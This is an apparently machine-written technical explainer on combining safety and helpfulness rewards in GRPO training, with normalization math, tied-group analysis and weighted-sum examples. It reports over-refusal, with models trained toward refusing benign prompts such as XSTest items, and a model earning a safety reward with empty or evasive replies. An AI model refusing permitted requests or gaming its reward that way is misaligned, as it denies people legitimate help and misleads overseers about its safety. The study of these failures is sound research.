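# Combining safety and helpfulness rewards in group-relative policy optimization (GRPO)

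## How GRPO turns rewards into updates, and the two scores to be combined

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method for training language models. In reinforcement learning, the model answers a prompt, a scoring program gives the answer a number called the reward, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward answers more likely. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and evaluates each one only by how far its reward is above or below the others' rewards.

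GRPO was developed to train models on mathematics problems, where one score per response (right or wrong) is enough. Safety training needs two scores, one for safety and one for helpfulness, but the standard GRPO formula takes a single reward per response. Developers therefore have to choose how to combine the scores, and some methods that look different have the same effect once GRPO has compared the responses.

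### Why one score is not enough

A harmful prompt is a request that a model should not fulfil as asked. A benign prompt is one it should fulfil, even if the wording sounds alarming, as in "How do I kill a Python process?"

If the reward measures only safety, a refusal earns the maximum reward on every harmful prompt, and so do many worse responses. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how to make a Molotov cocktail. A model can earn the safety reward by saying "I'm sorry", remarking that cocktails are sweet, or returning an empty response. The paper's early GRPO runs used only harmful prompts and a safety reward. The reward soon reached its maximum, the responses got shorter, and the model began to refuse harmless requests.

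Over-refusal means refusing benign prompts. Researchers usually measure it with harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as those in the XSTest benchmark. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four reasoning models before and after plain GRPO safety training. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, the share of harmful responses on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 52.3% to 18.8%, while refusals on XSTest rose from 0.4% to 25.6%. On Qwen3-4B, XSTest refusals stayed at 0.8%, but the harmful share fell only from 38.2% to 32.6%. Across the four models, larger drops in harmful responses came with larger rises in XSTest refusals. Four models are too few to establish a rule, but one would expect this pattern if part of the safety gain came from indiscriminate refusing.

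Over-refusal can arise even though the rewards on harmful prompts contain no information about benign ones. The same weights produce the answers to both, so an update that makes "I'm sorry" more likely after one alarming question tends to make it more likely after other questions that sound alarming, including benign ones.

Rewarding helpfulness alone has the opposite problem, because it favors answering harmful requests. If the score measures how well a response serves the request, a good bomb recipe scores highest when a user asks for one. A model can trivially maximize the safety score by refusing everything or the helpfulness score by answering everything, but either strategy does badly on the other score.

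### One training step

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematics model from the company DeepSeek, introduced GRPO as a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) that requires fewer computing resources. PPO trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and instead uses the average reward of the responses sampled for the same prompt.

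The current model samples a group of G responses to the prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used G = 64, and Kim and colleagues used G = 8 in their safety training.

**Scoring.** A judge or reward model gives each response a reward, r_1 to r_G. In safety work the scorer is usually a trained model. For example, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) scores safety as one minus the highest harmfulness score that a moderation classifier gives the final answer. It scores helpfulness on harmless prompts by averaging the scores from a reward model and a language-model judge.

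**Computing advantages.** Write μ for the mean of the group's rewards and σ for their standard deviation. The advantage of response i is

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Every token in the response receives the same advantage. *SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO as treating the entire response as one unit and measuring it against a baseline that depends on the prompt. So if one dangerous paragraph gives a long answer a negative advantage, the harmless paragraphs receive that negative advantage too.

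**Updating, with a clip.** For each token, let ρ be its probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. The optimizer tries to increase

min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A )

averaged over the tokens of each response and then over the group. The clip function holds ρ between 1−ε and 1+ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.2. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, separates the two cases. For a positive advantage the expression becomes A·min(ρ, 1+ε), so there is nothing more to gain once the token's probability has risen by the fraction ε. For a negative advantage it becomes A·max(ρ, 1−ε), and the push stops once the probability has fallen by that fraction. The clip matters only when the optimizer takes several updates on the same responses. *DeepSeekMath* took a single update per batch of samples; ρ is 1 at that point,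 so the clip should hardly have come into play.

GRPO subtracts a penalty from this objective, equal to β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model and a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The divergence measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. Earlier PPO recipes put this penalty inside the reward. *DeepSeekMath* applies it directly to the objective, separately from the advantages, so it still pulls the model toward the reference model when every advantage is zero.

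β is 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* but 0.001 in both Kim and colleagues and Kim and Kumar. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, leave out the KL term. They argue that it exists to keep the model in the region where a learned reward model is accurate, and that a rule which checks a mathematical answer is accurate everywhere. That argument doesn't apply to safety training with learned judges, where a model that drifts far enough may produce text that scores well without being safe or useful.

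### What the advantage ignores

Two properties of the formula do much of the work in everything that follows, and both take a line of algebra.

Adding a constant c to every reward in the group raises the mean by c, so each difference r_i − μ is unchanged. The standard deviation measures spread, which doesn't change either, so the advantages stay the same.

Now multiply every reward by a positive constant a. The differences grow by the factor a, the standard deviation grows by the factor a, and the two cancel. Again the advantages are identical. (In practice software adds a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation is very slightly off when the rewards lie extremely close together.)

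The first property, shift invariance, means that GRPO's advantages don't depend on whether a group's rewards are high or low overall, so adding the same bonus to every response in a group has no effect. Suppose two responses to a harmful prompt have safety scores of 0.10 and 0.15, both of them bad. Their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as for two responses to another prompt with scores of 0.90 and 0.95. In the first group, training reinforces an unsafe response because it is slightly less unsafe than the other, a problem that Chen and colleagues also point out.

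Scale invariance can also amplify noise. Scores of 0.50 and 0.51 produce the same advantages as scores of 0 and 1, so a difference that may be judge noise changes the model as much as the difference between a refusal and a working recipe. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) analyzes this effect in recommender systems, where the reward was the share of 40 people who had named a recommended item. If only one response in a group of eight matched anyone's choice, it received the same advantage whether it matched one person or all 40. One run with this reward diverged, but another with an added control on response length trained normally, and the paper treats the amplification as a worst case. The paper includes no safety experiment, but fractional scores from safety judges can be amplified in the same way.

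The problem nearly disappears when rewards are 0 or 1. In a group of eight with at least one pass and one failure, σ lies between 0.33 and 0.50, so dividing by σ rescales different groups by similar amounts.

Both properties hold within each group separately, because GRPO computes advantages only among responses to the same prompt. It therefore never compares a refusal of a harmful prompt with a refusal of a benign one, however differently a judge scores them. Their effects combine only later, when the optimizer adds up the updates from all prompts in the batch and applies the sum to one set of weights.

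### Pass-or-fail rewards

Many safety rewards are binary: 1 if the judge finds the response safe, 0 if not. Let p be the pass rate, estimated by the share of the group that passes. The mean reward is then p and the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)). A passing response has the advantage (1−p)/√(p(1−p)), and a failing one −p/√(p(1−p)), which simplify to

pass: +√((1−p)/p)  failure: −√(p/(1−p))

If seven of eight responses are safe, each safe response gets an advantage of +0.38 and the unsafe one gets −2.65. These advantages sum to zero, as they always do. If only one of the eight is safe, it gets +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. Mroueh describes this pattern as an adaptive weighting. The formula mainly punishes the rare failure when the model usually succeeds, and mainly reinforces the rare success when it usually fails.

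This suits safety training well, since a developer wants to correct the occasional lapse in a mostly safe model. But the −2.65 applies to only one response out of eight and doesn't measure the size of the whole update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for binary rewards the update from a prompt, before clipping and the KL term, equals σ times the difference between the average gradient of the passing responses and that of the failing ones. For a given difference, the update is largest when half the responses pass (σ = 0.50), about a third smaller when seven of the eight pass (σ = 0.33), and zero when all eight get the same reward.

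### Leaving out the standard deviation

Liu and colleagues regard the division by σ as a mistake. Groups from very easy and very hard questions have a small σ, so dividing by it gives those questions extra weight, an effect they call question-level difficulty bias. They also object to averaging over each response's length, which dilutes the penalty on long wrong answers. Their variant, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), removes both, leaving an advantage of r_i − μ.

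| Safe responses out of 8 | GRPO: safe | GRPO: unsafe | Dr. GRPO: safe | Dr. GRPO: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.88 | −0.13 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.13 | −0.88 |

Dr. GRPO keeps shift invariance but not scale invariance. Doubling all rewards doubles all advantages, and a reward gap of 0.01 between two responses produces an advantage gap a hundred times smaller than a reward gap of 1 does. When two scores are combined with chosen weights, the overall size of the weights therefore matters under Dr. GRPO, while only their ratio matters under GRPO. Dr. GRPO's advantages are also smaller than GRPO's, so switching to it without changing β in effect strengthens the KL term.

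Whether the extra weight on hard prompts counts as a bias depends on the goal. With binary rewards, Dr. GRPO optimizes the average pass rate itself, whereas GRPO optimizes a transformed version that gives more weight to progress near 0% and near 100%. In a simulation with 6,000 artificial prompts, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO raised pass rates on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. In safety training, the hardest prompts are the ones the model nearly always answers unsafely, and a developer may well want the extra weight there.

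The direct comparisons of standard GRPO and Dr. GRPO come from mathematics. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each method and found that Dr. GRPO kept wrong answers much shorter while maintaining reasoning performance. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared them on a 1-billion-parameter model over 80 steps. Dr. GRPO reached accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs, against 0.526 for standard GRPO, a difference about as large as the one between the two Dr. GRPO runs. This suggests the choice matters little for final accuracy, at least in short runs with binary rewards. Neither experiment tested fractional safety and helpfulness scores.

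### Four responses to one harmful prompt

The rules for combining scores are easiest to compare on a single example. Suppose a user asks how to steal people's wallets, and the model samples four responses. A judge gives each response a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, where higher is better.

| Response | What it contains | s | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A bare refusal | 1 | 0 |
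| B | A refusal to coach theft, with a general account of how pickpockets work and how to guard against them | 1 | 0.6 |
| C | Detailed, usable instructions | 0 | 1 |
| D | A vague answer that encourages the theft but gives few specifics | 0 | 0.4 |

The scores are invented for illustration. Helpfulness here means how well a response serves the literal request, so C gets full marks and B, which covers part of the subject without the coaching, gets 0.6. A judge with different instructions might give C a helpfulness of zero on the grounds that nobody should want such an answer. That would remove much of the conflict between the scores, but only because the helpfulness score would already include a judgment about safety.

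Most developers would want B to rank first. But the safety score alone rates A and B the same, and the helpfulness score alone ranks C first. The order of A and D also matters, because D is unsafe but gets a higher helpfulness score than A, the refusal.

Worked examples with these four responses use the population standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared differences by G. Some software divides by G − 1 instead, which with four responses shrinks every advantage by about 13% but doesn't change their signs or order.

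## When every response in a group gets the same reward

The four responses to the wallet prompt split evenly on the safety score. If all four had been bare refusals, every safety score would be 1, the mean would be 1, and every difference r_i − μ would be 0, so GRPO would not make any of the responses more or less likely.

The advantage is undefined here because the numerator and σ are both 0, which gives 0/0. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *SCOPE-RL*, a paper on mathematical reasoning, that standard implementations set the advantage to zero in this case. Adding a small constant ε to σ gives the same value, since 0/(0 + ε) = 0.

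### Three kinds of tied group

A tied group is one in which all responses have the same reward. In safety training, ties can mean very different things.

| Group of four | Score used as reward | Rewards | Advantages | What a developer would want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt, every response a safe refusal | Safety | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | No change |
| Benign prompt, every response a refusal | Helpfulness | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Fewer refusals |
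| Harmful prompt, every response unsafe | Safety | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Safer responses |

When every response to a harmful prompt is a safe refusal, the model has nothing more to learn from the safety score, though the helpfulness score could still favor a refusal like B, which includes advice on guarding against theft, over a bare one. But GRPO also fails to correct the model when it refuses a benign prompt in every response, or when every response to a hard harmful prompt is unsafe. Advantages are shift-invariant, so they are the same for a row of ones as for a row of zeros and don't show which case has occurred.

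*DeShortcut-Align* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, proves that prompts with a pass rate of 0 or 1 contribute no gradient and concludes that training can leave them out as redundant. Discarding a harmful prompt that the model always answers unsafely does save computing time, because GRPO can't use it, but the unsafe behavior still needs correcting.

GRPO is limited because it learns only from responses the model itself produces. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models with simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful advice. They describe a model's initial safety as a filter on exploration, because GRPO can't reinforce harmful behavior that the model rarely generates. For the same reason, GRPO has difficulty reinforcing safe responses that the model rarely generates.

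### How often a group is mixed

Let p be the probability that a response passes, and assume that the G responses are independent samples. All of them pass with probability p^G and all of them fail with probability (1−p)^G. The group is mixed in every other case, so

P(mixed) = 1 − p^G − (1−p)^G

Chen and colleagues state this as their first theorem and add that the probability of a mixed group goes to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The formula is symmetric, so a prompt with a 1% pass rate yields mixed groups as rarely as one with a 99% pass rate.

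| Pass rate | Mixed groups, G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 90% or 10% | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 95% or 5% | 33.7% | 56.0% | 96.2% |
| 99% or 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 99.9% or 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |

If the model answers a harmful prompt safely 99% of the time, a group of eight responses contains both safe and unsafe answers to compare about once in 13 visits to that prompt. At 99.9%, this takes about 125 visits. Larger groups are more likely to include an unsafe response, but they require generating proportionally more responses per visit. A failure that occurs once in 100 responses takes about 100 responses to find, regardless of group size.

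If a model responds safely to a harmful request 99% of the time, a user who submits that request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one unsafe response. A developer who cares about persistent users therefore still needs to lower the failure rate on that prompt, but GRPO has almost stopped lowering it.

The theorem is simple probability and hard to dispute, but the argument also depends on the claim that reasoning models sit near the extremes. Chen and colleagues tested this by running plain GRPO on Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models with harmful prompts and a pass-or-fail safety reward. About half of the eight-response groups were entirely unsafe.

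That share is much higher than one would expect from average failure rates. A model that was unsafe half the time on every prompt would produce an all-unsafe group only 0.4% of the time. For half of its groups to be all-unsafe, it would have to be unsafe about 92% of the time on every prompt. Before training, the four models in the paper's main comparison gave harmful responses to between 35% and 57% of HarmBench requests. HarmBench is not the training set, so the comparison is loose, but the most likely explanation is that the model is nearly always unsafe on some prompts and nearly always safe on others. The average unsafe rate is therefore a poor predictor of how many groups will tie.

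### How the update shrinks as a prompt gets easier

The mixed-group probability is how often a group gives GRPO a learning signal. It doesn't measure how far the weights move on average, which is easiest to calculate in the limit of very large groups, where the share of passing responses is p.

By the identity from Bay and Yearick given earlier, the GRPO update from a prompt is σ times u − v, where u is the average gradient of the safe responses and v that of the unsafe ones. (A response's gradient is the direction in which to change the weights to make it more likely.) In a very large group σ is √(p(1−p)), so the update is

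√(p(1−p))·(u − v)

Dr. GRPO skips the division by σ, which multiplies the update by σ once more:

p(1−p)·(u − v)

If the gap between u and v stays about the same size, the update shrinks in proportion to p(1−p) under Dr. GRPO and in proportion to the square root of p(1−p) under GRPO. The gap is exactly constant on the artificial prompt that Bay and Yearick simulated, where a single number sets the pass rate. In a real model, the gap can change during training, so these rates describe only the factor that multiplies it.

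Suppose the safe rate p on a harmful prompt rises from 50% to 99%. Then p(1−p) falls from 0.25 to 0.0099, a factor of 25, while its square root falls from 0.50 to about 0.10, a factor of 5. Dividing by σ therefore seems to preserve much more of the signal on easy prompts.

With groups of eight, most of that benefit disappears. In a very large group at p = 0.999, each failure would get an advantage of about −32. In a group of eight, a failure's advantage can't go below the −2.65 in the earlier table, and nearly all groups contain no failures. The next table compares the expected size of the update with its size at a 50% pass rate, holding the gap between u and v fixed.

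| Safe rate on the prompt | Dr. GRPO, any group size | GRPO, very large groups | GRPO, groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 36% | 60% | 45% |
| 99% | 4.0% | 20% | 5.6% |
| 99.9% | 0.4% | 6.3% | 0.6% |

*Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) works out where the large-group formula stops being accurate. For groups of eight, its result translates to pass rates above roughly 88% or below roughly 12%. So when groups are small, GRPO mostly doesn't give very easy and very hard prompts, including hard harmful ones, the extra weight it is supposed to give them.

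### What acts on the model when the advantages are zero

When all the rewards in a group are equal, they contribute nothing to the update, but the KL term still pulls the model toward the reference model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that the KL term dominates the update on mathematics problems with no variation in reward. The paper identified these problems using 512 responses per problem from a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

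Whether the KL term's pull toward the reference model helps depends on the kind of tie. At the start of training, the two models are identical, so there is no pull. Later, if the model has learned to refuse a benign prompt that the reference model used to answer, the KL term pulls it back toward answering. On a harmful prompt that the model has learned to refuse, the same term pulls it back toward the reference model's less safe behavior. On a hard harmful prompt that both models answer unsafely, the pull is either toward unsafe behavior or close to zero. With β at 0.001, as in the two safety papers by Kim and coauthors, these effects should be weak.

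Some recipes also add an entropy bonus, which encourages exploration by rewarding the model for spreading probability over many different responses. Chen and colleagues argue that this bonus makes matters worse on hard harmful prompts, leading to what they call unsafe diversification, in which the model's responses become more varied but remain unsafe.

Their second theorem makes the argument precise. Take a hard prompt and assume that all the responses the model can reach from where it is are unsafe and earn the same reward. Call this set U. The advantages vanish, and the optimizer is left to maximize

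−λ_KL · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λ_H · H(π)

over distributions π on U, where π_ref is the reference model's distribution, H is the entropy, and the two λ's set the strength of each term. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to 1, gives the solution

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^α, where α = λ_KL / (λ_KL + λ_H)

If both coefficients are positive, α lies between 0 and 1. Raising probabilities to the power α and rescaling them then makes them more equal. Suppose the reference model gives one unsafe response a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and the two coefficients are equal, so α = ½. The square roots of these probabilities are in the ratio 3 to 1, so the new probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. The trained model therefore produces the rarer unsafe response 2.5 times as often as the reference model does.

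Without an entropy bonus, λ_H is 0 and α is 1, so the solution is the reference distribution itself and the theorem predicts no diversification. The GRPO objective described earlier has a KL term but no entropy bonus, so the diversification result applies only to GRPO variants that add this bonus.

The theorem also depends on U containing only unsafe responses, so it assumes rather than shows that the entropy bonus keeps a model unsafe. Over all possible responses, including refusals, the same bonus would move some probability toward safe ones too. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that entropy doesn't inherently favor unsafe responses, and their argument relies on refusals being out of practical reach on hard prompts. The derivation also treats each prompt as if it had its own adjustable distribution. In a real model, updates from other prompts change the same weights and may bring refusals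 within reach.

Their measurements fit the theorem. On difficult harmful prompts under plain GRPO, the unsafe rate stayed high while the semantic entropy of the unsafe responses, a measure of how much they differ in meaning, increased throughout training. But they set both λ_KL and λ_H to 1.0. That KL coefficient is 25 times the one in *DeepSeekMath* and 1,000 times the one in the papers by Kim and coauthors, so the terms that act on tied groups were unusually strong. They also didn't run an ablation without the entropy bonus, which would show whether the unsafe responses would have diversified anyway.

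### Near-ties

Exact ties are common with pass-or-fail rewards and coarse grading scales. They can also arise from how a developer combines the safety and helpfulness scores, for instance by multiplying them. A reward model that outputs a decimal number almost never produces exact ties and produces near-ties instead. GRPO gives every response in an exact tie an advantage of zero, but it enlarges the small differences in a near-tie when it divides by the group's standard deviation.

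A judge might give four refusals of a benign prompt helpfulness scores of 0.00, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, even though all four are useless to the person asking. The mean is 0.015 and the standard deviation is 0.0112, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. If the judge had rounded its scores to one decimal place, all four advantages would have been zero.

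The constant ε in the denominator is far too small to prevent this. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) uses ε = 0.0001, which would reduce the largest advantage among the four refusals only from 1.34 to 1.33. The scores would have to be a hundred times closer together, at 0.0000, 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0003, before ε roughly halved the advantages.

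These full-size updates aren't necessarily bad. If the refusal with 0.03 scored higher because it pointed the user to a useful source, reinforcing it might be a first step away from refusing. But if the judge's scores fluctuate by a few hundredths anyway, the update is random. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as the response's true value plus noise. Normalization gives every group the same total spread, so noise dominates the update when it is large compared with the true differences. In the paper's experiments on open-ended writing and chat with a learned reward model, leaving out the division by σ improved the quality and variety of responses. It made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise. Safety and helpfulness judges are more like the learned reward model, so the writing and chat results are the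 most relevant evidence here, even though the experiments didn't concern safety.

*RAGEN-2* (2026), a paper on training models to act as agents, derives a lower limit on the error of GRPO's update for a single prompt. The limit is proportional to the noise variance divided by the reward variance, so halving the reward variance doubles the limit if everything else stays the same.

In one case near-ties made training fail outright. *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) describes a search system whose rewards had a sampling variance of around 0.00001. In groups where all responses should have received the same reward, normalization increased this variance to 1. The researchers first tried normalizing over the whole batch, but the advantages then mostly reflected how difficult each query was. Subtracting the group mean without dividing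 by σ solved the problem. Applied to the four refusals, that rule gives advantages between −0.015 and +0.015, which are appropriately small.

A secondary reward can create near-ties as well. In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, Gwak and Ritter (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems. The main reward was +1 if an answer agreed with the group's majority and −1 otherwise, and a bonus or penalty of at most 0.05 was added for the style of reasoning. In a group of eight with one dissenting answer, the main reward dominates, and two agreeing responses at opposite ends of the bonus scale differ by only about 0.15 in advantage. When all eight agree, only the style bonus varies. Normalization cancels its weight, so the same two responses can differ by about 3. Random bonuses would be amplified just as much. Similarly, if a small term for length or formatting is added to a safety reward,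 that term should determine the whole update once every response in the group is safe.

### A GRPO run that learned nothing from 30 prompts

Latif and colleagues report a safety-training run that showed no learning, possibly because of tied rewards. They wanted to make VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, safer with only 30 training prompts, 15 harmful and 15 benign. GRPO sampled eight responses per prompt, and a judge graded each on a five-point scale for harmfulness or helpfulness. During training, the model received a system prompt with instructions to refuse harmful requests and help with benign ones.

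Their explanation is that the system prompt made ties likely. With it, the model could produce eight clean refusals of a harmful request, all with the maximum reward, or eight equally helpful answers to a benign one. Training used eight prompts per step for 300 steps, so each prompt came up about 80 times. Once the responses to a prompt had become uniform, the model learned nothing more from it, and the few prompts that still produced mixed groups dominated the updates. By the formula above, a prompt with a 99% pass rate would produce a mixed group about six times in 80.

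This explanation is plausible, but Latif and colleagues did not record the share of tied groups, and they describe it as an explanation, not a measurement. Their other results complicate it. Runs with more prompts mostly ended with lower unsafe rates, from 21.3% with 30 prompts and 23.7% with 50 to 15.2% with 1,000. But the untrained model had an unsafe rate of 15.4%, so even the run with 1,000 prompts brought no clear improvement. If the exploratory runs used the same test, the smallest ones made the model less safe. Ties alone would leave a model roughly where it started, so a worse result would suggest overfitting to the few prompts that still produced mixed groups, or chance, since the paper doesn't document matching seeds or training budgets for these runs.

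A different optimizer did make progress with 30 prompts and the same reward, lowering the unsafe rate from 15.4% to 9.9%. It added random noise to the model's weights, compared the average rewards of the resulting models, and limited how far the weights could move from their starting point. Because this method compares whole models, it can still learn when all the responses to one prompt get equal rewards. The training budgets differed too much to credit the optimizer alone, but the result suggests that the 30 prompts contained something to learn.

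### Monitoring tied groups

Logging the share of tied groups takes almost no extra computation, because the trainer already computes σ for every group. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) defines the Advantage Collapse Rate as the share of groups in a batch whose σ is below a threshold, typically 0.000001. *SCOPE-RL* uses the complement, the fraction of prompts whose rewards vary at all.

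A single count of tied groups mixes the harmless ties with the harmful ones. *EP-GRPO* (2026), in its review of earlier work, cites a finding that the rate of groups without a gradient varies drastically between tasks when a model trains on several at once. For safety training, it makes sense to keep four counts: harmful prompts with only safe responses, harmful prompts with only unsafe responses, benign prompts with only helpful answers, and benign prompts with only refusals. A rising count of all-safe groups is a sign of successful training. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) found this pattern in models that operate phone apps, where groups collapsed most often at average rewards close to 1. If all-unsafe or all-refusing groups persist, GRPO is making no progress on those prompts, and a developer has to supply a learning signal from elsewhere.

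None of these counts detects near-ties. The four refusals with scores from 0.00 to 0.03 have a σ about ten thousand times the Advantage Collapse Rate's usual threshold, so that metric doesn't count the group as collapsed. Thresholds on the advantages also miss near-ties. Chen and colleagues count an all-unsafe group as collapsed if its largest advantage is below 0.05, but dividing by σ raises at least one advantage to about 1 or more unless the scores are almost exactly equal.

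With decimal scores, a developer therefore needs to compare each group's raw σ with the judge's inconsistency. The developer can estimate that inconsistency by having the judge score a sample of responses twice. If the two scores for the same response typically differ by 0.02, a group with a σ of 0.01 is effectively tied, even though GRPO will give it a full-size update.

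## Adding the scores, before or after normalization

The simplest way to combine the two scores is to give each a fixed weight and add them:

r = w_s·s + w_h·h

GRPO then normalizes this total like any other reward. Two later variants, MO-GRPO and GDPO, instead standardize each score within the group and then add the results. The order matters because dividing by a standard deviation changes how much each score counts. In safety training, the order can determine whether an unsafe answer outranks a refusal.

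### The weight a score really gets

Let z_s = (s − μ_s)/σ_s be a response's standardized safety score, where μ_s and σ_s are the mean and standard deviation of safety in the group, and define z_h the same way for helpfulness. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so the GRPO advantage of the weighted sum is

A = (w_s·σ_s/σ_r)·z_s + (w_h·σ_h/σ_r)·z_h

where σ_r is the standard deviation of the total. The developer chose the weight w_s, but safety actually enters with the weight w_s·σ_s/σ_r. Both scores share the same σ_r, so their balance depends on w_s·σ_s against w_h·σ_h. With equal nominal weights, the score that varies more within the group dominates.

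The spread of scores varies from prompt to prompt, and so does the balance between safety and helpfulness. The next table assumes uncorrelated scores, a nominal weight of 1 for each, and a helpfulness spread of 0.20.

| Safety scores in a group of 8 | σ_s | Effective safety weight | Effective helpfulness weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 safe, 4 unsafe | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| 7 safe, 1 unsafe | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
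| Decimal scores close together | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| All equal | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Some of this is welcome. On a benign prompt nearly every response is safe, so helpfulness decides the update, as it should.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, state the effect as a theorem about correlations. In very large groups, the correlation between one score and the advantage equals that score's variance plus its covariances with the other scores, all divided by the product of σ_r and the score's standard deviation. They prove a matching result for Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division by σ_r. Leaving it out doesn't change the balance between the scores within a group, because the division scales them all equally.

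For the four responses to the wallet prompt, equal weights give totals of 1, 1.6, 1 and 0.4. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation 0.42, so the advantages are 0 for A, +1.41 for B, 0 for C and −1.41 for D. The best response gets the largest advantage, but C, the detailed instructions for theft, gets the same advantage as A, the bare refusal. Although safety has the larger effective weight here (1.18 against 0.85), C ties with A because it scores one point higher on helpfulness and one point lower on safety.

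The bottom row of the table has a worse consequence on harmful prompts. If every response is unsafe and the safety scores tie, the safety weight has no effect and helpfulness alone determines the advantages. Four unsafe answers with helpfulness scores of 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 get advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether the safety weight is 1 or 1,000. The weighted sum therefore trains the model to give the more detailed instructions, whereas a reward based on safety alone would give all four answers an advantage of zero. Chen and colleagues found that about half of their groups were entirely unsafe under plain GRPO, so this case could be common.

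*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how much damage a small secondary reward can do this way. Wang trained language-model agents on multi-step tasks in the simulated environment ALFWorld. Success earned 10 points and failure 0, and a small bonus rewarded the model for predicting what it would observe next. When all attempts at a task failed, their rewards differed mostly because of the bonus, and dividing by the standard deviation cancelled the bonus's coefficient. With coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the success rate ended at 0% or 1%. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored the success rate to that of training without the bonus.

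The same problem arises in safety training with a weighted sum when safety, the main reward, is tied across a group. Dr. GRPO would reduce the problem here too, because its advantages for the four unsafe answers range only from −0.3 to +0.3. These are small compared with the advantages in a group that mixes safe and unsafe answers, if safety has a large weight. A helpfulness judge that gives no credit for harmful instructions would remove the problem.

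### How large the safety weight has to be

If the helpfulness weight is 1 and the safety weight is w, the refusal A scores w and the instructions C score 1, so A ranks higher when w is above 1. Any w above 1 ranks refusals above unsafe answers in every group where safety is pass-or-fail and helpfulness lies between 0 and 1, because an unsafe answer can score at most one point higher than a refusal on helpfulness.

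| Safety weight w | A (bare refusal) | B (refusal with useful advice) | C (detailed instructions) | D (vague encouragement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |
| 2 | +0.59 | +1.29 | −0.59 | −1.29 |
| 5 | +0.86 | +1.12 | −0.86 | −1.12 |
| 10 | +0.94 | +1.06 | −0.94 | −1.06 |

A larger weight reduces helpfulness somewhat. B leads A by 0.70 at w = 2 but by just 0.12 at w = 10, so training only weakly favors adding the useful advice while the group still contains unsafe answers.

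Decimal safety scores raise the minimum safety weight. If a judge gives the refusal 0.9 and the unsafe answer 0.5, the weight must be above 2.5 for the safety gap of 0.4 to outweigh a helpfulness gap of up to 1. No finite weight is large enough for every case, because the safety gap can be arbitrarily small.

An unsafe answer can also become more likely even when it ranks below a refusal, because its reward can still be above the group mean. For example, suppose a group of eight has one bare refusal, one unsafe answer with detailed instructions, and six unsafe answers that are unhelpful. At w = 2, the refusal gets a reward of 2, the detailed answer gets 1, and the other six get 0, so the mean is 0.375. The refusal's advantage is +2.33, but the detailed answer's is also positive, at +0.90, so training makes that answer more likely.

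This example has the worst possible mix of scores for a group with one safe response, so a weight w that prevents the problem here prevents it in every such group. The mean score in a group of G is (w + 1)/G, and the instructions score below it only if w is greater than G − 1. The weight must therefore exceed 7 for groups of eight and 63 for groups of 64.

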